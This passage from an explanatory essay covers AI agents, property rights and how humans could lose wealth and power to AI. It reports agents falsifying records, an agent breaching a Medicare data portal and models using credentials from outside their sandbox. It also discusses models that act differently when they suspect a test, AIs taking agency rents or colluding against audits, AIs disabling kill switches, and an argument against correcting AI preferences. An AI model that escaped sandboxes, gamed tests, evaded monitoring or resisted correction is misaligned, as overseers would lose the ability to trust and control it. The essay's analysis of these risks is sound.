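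This is still weak evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The agents ran on a handful of OpenAI's models and shared an interest in fooling the same scorer, so they were more like copies of one party than a society of separate owners. METR also had only six days at OpenAI and relied on sometimes unreliable AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that the agents being studied had falsified.

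A single agent can also intrude, as an OpenAI agent did in June when it breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September. Before then, the government could not have gone to court over it. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

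California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Any penalty could affect future agents only by changing how OpenAI trains and supervises them.

### How much training can change

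Developers can change this behaviour quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment that an agent is not supposed to leave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

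| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a similar improvement in replays of another incident, in which runs of one Claude model had interfered with public code repositories. That model began the attack again in 83 per cent of replays, and newer Claude models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. None of these models owned anything, so owning property cannot explain why the newer ones behaved better.

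It is harder to tell whether the agents would behave as well outside a test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of the model considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one of the institute's tests.

Suppose an agent never strays when it suspects a test, and otherwise strays as often as Mythos 5 did, in 39 per cent of scenarios. If it suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, it will stray in about 1.6 per cent of scenarios (0.04 × 39). A rate of 3.1 per cent is therefore possible even if the agent is no more trustworthy than Mythos 5 when it thinks nobody is watching. This calculation does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because the two organisations ran different tests.

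### Testing whether ownership would restrain an agent

These trials and incidents don't test Salib, Goldstein and Assadi's main claim, because the agents had no property to lose. Anchor could lose simulated credits, but its instructions rewarded conflict more than wealth. The evidence does show that capable agents sometimes ignore other people's property when it gets in the way of a goal, and that hundreds of them can do so together.

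Experimenters could test the claim by comparing agents that have savings with agents that have none. Every agent would work on a long project that needed paid computing time. Half could keep their earnings from week to week and spend them on the project. The experimenters would empty the other half's accounts every evening and pay for the same amount of computing time themselves, so that both groups could get equally far. Every agent would sometimes have a chance to take money from a neighbour.

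Suppose an agent has saved 100 and can steal 20, and a court confiscates everything it owns if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is 30 per cent, stealing leaves it with an expected 0.7 × 120 = 84, less than the 100 it already has. An agent without savings can expect to gain 0.7 × 20 = 14 by stealing. If agents with savings stole much less often than agents without, ownership would have deterred them.

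The precedent argument needs a harder test, without a court. Some thefts would be visible to every other agent and others would stay secret. If Assadi is right, agents with savings should steal less when others can see and copy them. The experimenters could then vary whether the victim is another AI or a human, and whether the victim works or lives off savings. If visible theft from other AIs became rare but theft from idle humans did not, the agents would be making the distinction that Grace fears.

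The experimenters would need about 80 independent runs per condition to reliably detect a fall in the rate of theft from 40 to 20 per cent, so five would not be enough. A town of ten agents counts as one run because the agents influence one another.

Researchers would also have to check that the agents cared about their savings, for example by offering them cheap insurance against losing the money. An agent that turned it down might not value the money, and in that case its thefts would not be evidence of whether ownership restrains agents that do.

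Even a well-designed trial could only imitate a world in which nobody can punish the agents, because the experimenters can switch the agents off at any time and capable agents will probably know it.

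## How humans could lose wealth and power without theft

AI agents that obeyed every property rule could still end up owning almost everything. In Quillette, Hanson divides the future economy into AIs, people who own AIs or things AIs need (such as hardware, energy, patents and land), and everyone else. If all three groups save and lose wealth to theft at similar rates, he expects the wealth of AIs and their owners to grow relative to everyone else's as AIs become more valuable.

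Almost everyone alive today is in the last group. If AI suddenly took over most work, these people could no longer earn a living, and Hanson writes that most humans might starve without enough charity. He doubts that local taxes could pay for a basic income everywhere, because the new economy might be concentrated in a few places. He suggests insurance that pays out only if AI suddenly takes most jobs. The insurer would have to hold AI-related assets from around the world, so that its wealth rose as the claims arrived.

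### How fast the shares could change

Hanson expects AIs' share of wealth to grow if they are more patient or more productive than humans. Patience alone can be enough. Suppose humans own 95 per cent of all wealth and AIs own 5 per cent, and both earn an annual return of 20 per cent. Humans spend three-quarters of their return, so their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. AIs spend nothing, so theirs grows by 20 per cent.

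| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 155 | 31 | 83% |
| 22 | 278 | 276 | 50% |
| 40 | 669 | 7,349 | 8% |
| 60 | 1,775 | about 282,000 | 0.6% |

After 40 years humans are seven times richer than at the start, and they have also spent a great deal. Nobody has taken anything from them, but they own only about 8 per cent of total wealth. If AIs had started with 0.5 per cent instead of 5, they would have matched human wealth about 18 years later than they did.

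The result depends heavily on how much humans spend. Trammell and Patel point out that many of the best investments are open only to large private investors, and that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. But humans who reinvested everything would still own about 91 per cent after 40 years, even if worse investments limited their return to 18 per cent.

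People who became seven times richer could still afford less of some things. Total wealth in the example grows eightyfold. If land prices rose as much, a person who owned no land and whose wealth grew at the human average could afford less than a tenth as much land as before. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which humans lose influence but may live better, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Rising prices for land and energy could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment.

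Averages also hide differences among people. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares at all, so a sevenfold rise in share values would not make them richer.

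### The cost of an agent nobody can monitor

AIs could also gain from managing human property. Managers can keep some of the gains for themselves when distant owners cannot see exactly what they do, and economists call these gains "agency rents". Hanson expects AIs to earn such rents when their owners cannot easily follow their work, and says owners would have to offer them incentives, as they do with human managers.

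Those incentives can be expensive. Imagine an AI that manages an estate worth 100 and could secretly divert 4 a year, with a 20 per cent chance of being caught and dismissed. To keep it honest at a discount factor of 0.95, the owner has to pay it a bonus of at least 1.05 a year, which it would lose if dismissed. If the chance of catching the AI falls to 5 per cent, the minimum bonus rises to 4.2 a year, more than the AI could have taken. The bonus is lawful, but like the theft it prevents, it moves wealth from the owner to the AI.

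Small annual fees could shift wealth from humans to AIs. If AIs started with nothing, earned the same returns as humans and charged 1 per cent of human wealth each year to manage it, the human share of total wealth would fall to half in 69 years. At 5 per cent, it would take less than 14 years.

Some people fear that agency rents will grow as AIs become more intelligent than their owners. Hanson replies in Quillette that the economic literature so far does not support this. But that literature is about human managers, who are seldom far more intelligent than the people who employ them. Owners could use one AI to audit another, which would keep rents down as long as the two did not collude.

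The quality of the AI an owner can afford may also matter. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns of a feedback loop in which rich people and companies buy more capable agents, get better deals through them, and use the gains to buy still better agents. In Anthropic's staff market, people with weaker agents got worse prices but did not rate their deals as less fair, so people who lost wealth this way might never complain.

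### Whether AIs would own anything

All this assumes that AIs can hold wealth and spend it as they like. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, challenges this assumption. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition would not force people to give AIs property, because an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profit.

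Even AIs that earned wages might save little. Developers can copy them cheaply, so competition could push their pay down to the cost of the chips and electricity they use. Hanson expects this, so his account of growing AI wealth relies mainly on patience and agency rents. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that governments could tax any wages above that cost at more than 50 per cent. It concludes that a small group of human owners would probably hold most of the wealth, unless AIs are misaligned.

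*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) examines what happens if AIs do control their earnings. In its model, production needs both physical capital, such as computers and robots, and thinking, which humans or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the thinking, thinking is no longer scarce and physical capital limits production. The share of income going to owners of physical capital then approaches 100 per cent, while the shares going to human work and AI software approach zero.

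In one scenario, a "dual" economy, AIs respect human property and both sides accumulate capital. The human part keeps operating, but the AIs' share of all capital tends towards 100 per cent. Inequality among humans may fall, because the fast-growing fortunes no longer belong to people.

The model does not specify people's preferences or the structure of markets, so it gives no timetable. The conclusion also depends on humans working mainly with their own machines and AI tools in a slower-growing part of the economy. People who owned large stakes in the fast-growing part would keep up much better.

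### Taxing what AIs own

Governments could recover part of the growth through taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider an economy in which autonomous AIs produce most of the value and use much of it for purposes other than human consumption. Taxes on wages and human spending would then raise too little, so the government would have to tax the AIs' capital.

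They treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock when a larger catch today leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 per cent. More patient people would choose a lower tax.

In the earlier example, if a 4 per cent tax slowed the growth of AI wealth from 20 to 16 per cent a year, AIs would own about 1,890 after 40 years instead of 7,349. The tax would raise about 76 in the 40th year, three-quarters of all the wealth at the start. Even if humans spent all the revenue, they would own 26 per cent of total wealth instead of 8 per cent.

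However, the tax would have to stay in place. AIs would gain by spending up to 76 a year to get rid of it, which is 11 per cent of everything humans owned. Korinek and Lockwood work out which tax would be best for humans, assuming humans still set it.

### Pensioners and voters

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AIs might accept such a tax. He compares humans with pensioners, and estimates that an American with a six-figure income pays roughly 20 per cent of it to old people. Few would give that much to a stranger voluntarily. They pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse, though they might leave if the rate were 99 per cent. A 4 per cent tax on capital that earns 20 per cent would also take a fifth of the return.

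Patel adds that humans start with plenty of leverage, because they own the computers, factories and power contracts that the first advanced AIs will need. An AI company could build its own civilisation in the desert, but it would grow much faster by leasing a car factory. He therefore wants AIs to join human legal systems early, under rules that are not too burdensome.

Critics object that pensioners have political power. Americans over 65 cast roughly a quarter of the votes in presidential elections, and politicians who cut their benefits risk losing office. Workers also have reasons to support pensioners, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. AIs have neither of these reasons to support humans, although Assadi argues that they may one day live on savings too.

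Humans would have one advantage over pensioners if AIs could not vote, because humans would hold all the votes. Arbel and colleagues, who propose companies owned by humans and run by AIs, rely on this to answer the objection that such companies would gradually disempower people. They write that humans would still elect representatives and regulate AI, and could redistribute the gains to those who lost their jobs.

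The critics doubt that votes would be enough, because it is hard to find a group that lost all its economic importance and kept its political power. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think this kind of argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country supports large numbers of destitute, disabled and elderly people whose work has little market value. But most of these people can vote, and they have relatives and neighbours who work, pay taxes and serve in the police. Their treatment is therefore weaker evidence about how people would fare in a society where nobody's work had much market value.

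### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their people partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and labour. This gives citizens influence beyond their votes, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. In August 1991, for instance, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI police would have much less to fear from its citizens.

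The closest existing examples are rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxing their people. Many are autocracies. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which mainly studies wages, names Norway as a counterexample because it is a democracy that invests its oil revenue in a fund that probably benefits most citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still needs its people to work. Its example therefore supports building good institutions before the money arrives, but is little evidence of whether they would last if nobody's work mattered.

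Basic income would not remove the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people living on government payments would depend for their economic security on the government continuing to act in their interest, at a time when it has fewer reasons to.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may neglect ordinary citizens, but doubts that the presidents and company heads who control AI would also lose power if their AIs were truthful and obedient. It argues that these few dozen people would see the danger coming and have strong reasons to cooperate against it. The essay's guess is that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Most property owners are not among the few dozen, so they could still lose power even if this argument is right.

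The essay also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges. This is reasonable early in the wealth example, where humans still own 83 per cent of the wealth after a decade. Twelve years later they own half, and AIs as rich as humans could oppose any remedy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different doubt, that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause in progress would give people more time to act.

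### Aristocrats and samurai

At the start of the industrial revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled most governments. In theory they could have bought the factories and railways and remained dominant. Some did invest in industry, but as a class they lost their dominance.

In Britain, farm rents fell before the great landowners lost their political power. In 1909 the House of Lords, where they sat, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The government called two elections and threatened to create hundreds of new lords, and in 1911 the Lords gave up their power to block tax bills. Steep rises in estate duty followed, and the landowners lost much of their property. Parliament made all of these changes lawfully.

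Falling rents were only part of the cause, because Parliament had also given most working men the vote and the wars had to be paid for. The newly powerful group was also made up of voters, whereas AIs would not have the vote at first.

Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century. Most of their descendants do not live on inherited land, and in countries such as Russia the nobility lost everything in revolutions. Some people see the history of the British aristocracy as encouraging because many of its descendants are still rich, but Britain's peers were always a tiny group, numbering about 320 in England and Scotland when the two countries united in 1707.

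Japan's samurai fell much faster. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) mentions them as swordsmen who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. They were also rentiers, since most lived on hereditary stipends that took up a large part of government revenue. Japan introduced conscription in 1873. Three years later the government converted the stipends into bonds, which cut many samurai's incomes sharply. Some rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them.

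The samurai were legally entitled to stipends from a state that no longer needed them as soldiers. Humans living on a basic income would be in a similar position. Many of the ministers who abolished the stipends were samurai themselves, so having members of their own group in government did little to protect the samurai.

### Does owning capital protect people?

People who expect capital to matter more than ever point out that money doesn't reliably buy talent today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and had far more money for most of the time since, yet SpaceX pulled well ahead. Unlike a brilliant engineer, an AI that does research can be copied, so anyone with enough computers could have the best one. Money would then buy results more reliably, and people without it could no longer get ahead by talent, so those who were rich when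 AI took over such work would tend to stay rich.

Others answer that human owners would lose their lead even if capital became more important. Landowners held the most valuable asset before the industrial revolution, but most of the growth that followed came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, which other people built. Investors today can buy an index fund, but it mostly holds established companies and misses many new ones. Owners also have less practical control over a company than the managers who run it day to day, and that gap would widen if AIs managed companies in industries that humans barely understood.

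The two sides agree that most people would lose influence, since most own little. They disagree about whether the rich would keep theirs, which depends largely on whether AIs work faithfully for their owners. If the aristocrats had owned 90 per cent of the capital, and 90 per cent of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them, they would hardly have lost their position. An owner whose AIs had no goal except to serve her would be in that situation, but if they had goals of their own, she would be more like the landlord who rented a field to a mill owner without knowing what the mill would earn.

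Carvalho worries most about the case in which owners do keep control. He describes an unlikely but extreme outcome (a "tail risk") in which governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to compete with other countries. These companies then absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and can punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. Rich and poor have always depended on each other for work, production and defence. Carvalho expects that once this dependence ends, elites will have no incentive to support a basic income and some incentive to undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms.

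He also thinks people may stop investing in skills that AI makes unprofitable, and so become less productive just when they most need something to offer. His prediction that a few companies would absorb much of the economy depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up. He says his other two concerns, the broken dependence between rich and poor and the loss of human skills, do not depend on this. He recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions.

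### Ways to share the capital

If ownership does protect people, spreading it widely makes sense. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give ordinary people over the capital itself. The last column below adds an obvious way each could fail.

| Proposal | Who controls the capital | How people could lose the income |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Rich owners | Owners stop giving |
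| Basic income | Private owners, whom the state taxes | The state cuts the payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | The state keeps the dividends |
| Basic capital | Citizens, as shareholders | People sell, or new laws weaken small shareholders |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Citizens, who can shut machines down | Somebody disables the switches |

A sovereign wealth fund can collect dividends wherever a company moves, so companies can't escape it as easily as a national tax. Basic capital goes further by giving each citizen shares directly. Growiec and colleagues warn that basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could sell or accumulate the shares. They favour either basic capital or a basic income paid for by capital taxes. In their model, a tax on AI services would help at first, but its effect would fade because software's share of income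 tends to zero.

A basic income would also have to grow with the economy. If it stayed fixed while output grew by 15 per cent a year, its share of output would fall to about a sixteenth of its original level in 20 years. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases. Shares in the capital itself would grow in value automatically.

Kill switches would let each citizen shut down or destroy some piece of equipment. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that doing it badly would carry immense risks. They include it because it would replace the power to switch off labour by striking, which workers would lose if their labour became worthless. But AIs or rich owners would have a strong reason to disable the switches, and a criminal who got hold of them could threaten a city's electricity.

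None of these schemes is fully self-enforcing. According to Trammell and Ho, each rich person today pays taxes that help fund a legal system, which makes the others pay and punishes anyone who stops. The same arrangement could sustain payments to people who produce nothing, but it could also break down if the richest owners renegotiated it among themselves. This is why Trammell and Ho understand the wish for a stronger guarantee.

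Every scheme except philanthropy needs a government to set it up. People have the most influence over governments while their work is still valuable, which is a reason to spread ownership before it seems necessary.

### Whether a peaceful loss would be bad

People might also hand over wealth and influence willingly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which competition rewards those who give AIs more freedom, and people adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that an AI's wish to make paperclips is a perfectly good use of resources. Those who object invest less in AI and fall behind. The author presents this as the strongest form of an argument they find mostly unconvincing.

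Matthew Barnett, who expects AIs to find compromise more profitable than war, thinks a peaceful decline in human influence would not necessarily be bad. He points out that many aristocrats lived well while their class lost power, because the new wealth of the industrial revolution mostly did not come at their expense. In his view, humans could likewise enjoy better medicine and far more comfort while holding only a tiny share of the economy.

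Barnett's moral argument compares AIs to children. Parents let their children grow up, acquire legal rights and perhaps become powerful, even though the children may not share their goals. Barnett sees no good reason to deny an AI with a sufficiently sophisticated mind the same freedom just because it runs on silicon. He finds it disturbing to treat such an AI's preferences as errors to be corrected whenever they differ from its owner's, much like engineering a human being to serve its parents.

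Critics often reply that children usually grow up to care about things their parents can recognise as valuable, whereas an AI might want only paperclips. Barnett predicts that advanced AIs will have rich and varied preferences, but nobody has built these AIs yet. Another critic asked whether Barnett would hand over all his belongings, since he could always change his values to approve of the new owner.

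Barnett does not count a transition as peaceful if AIs steal human wealth, make the planet uninhabitable or subvert the law until humans lose all their rights. Someone could therefore accept his ethics completely and still ask what would keep those rights in the law once AIs owned 99 per cent of everything.
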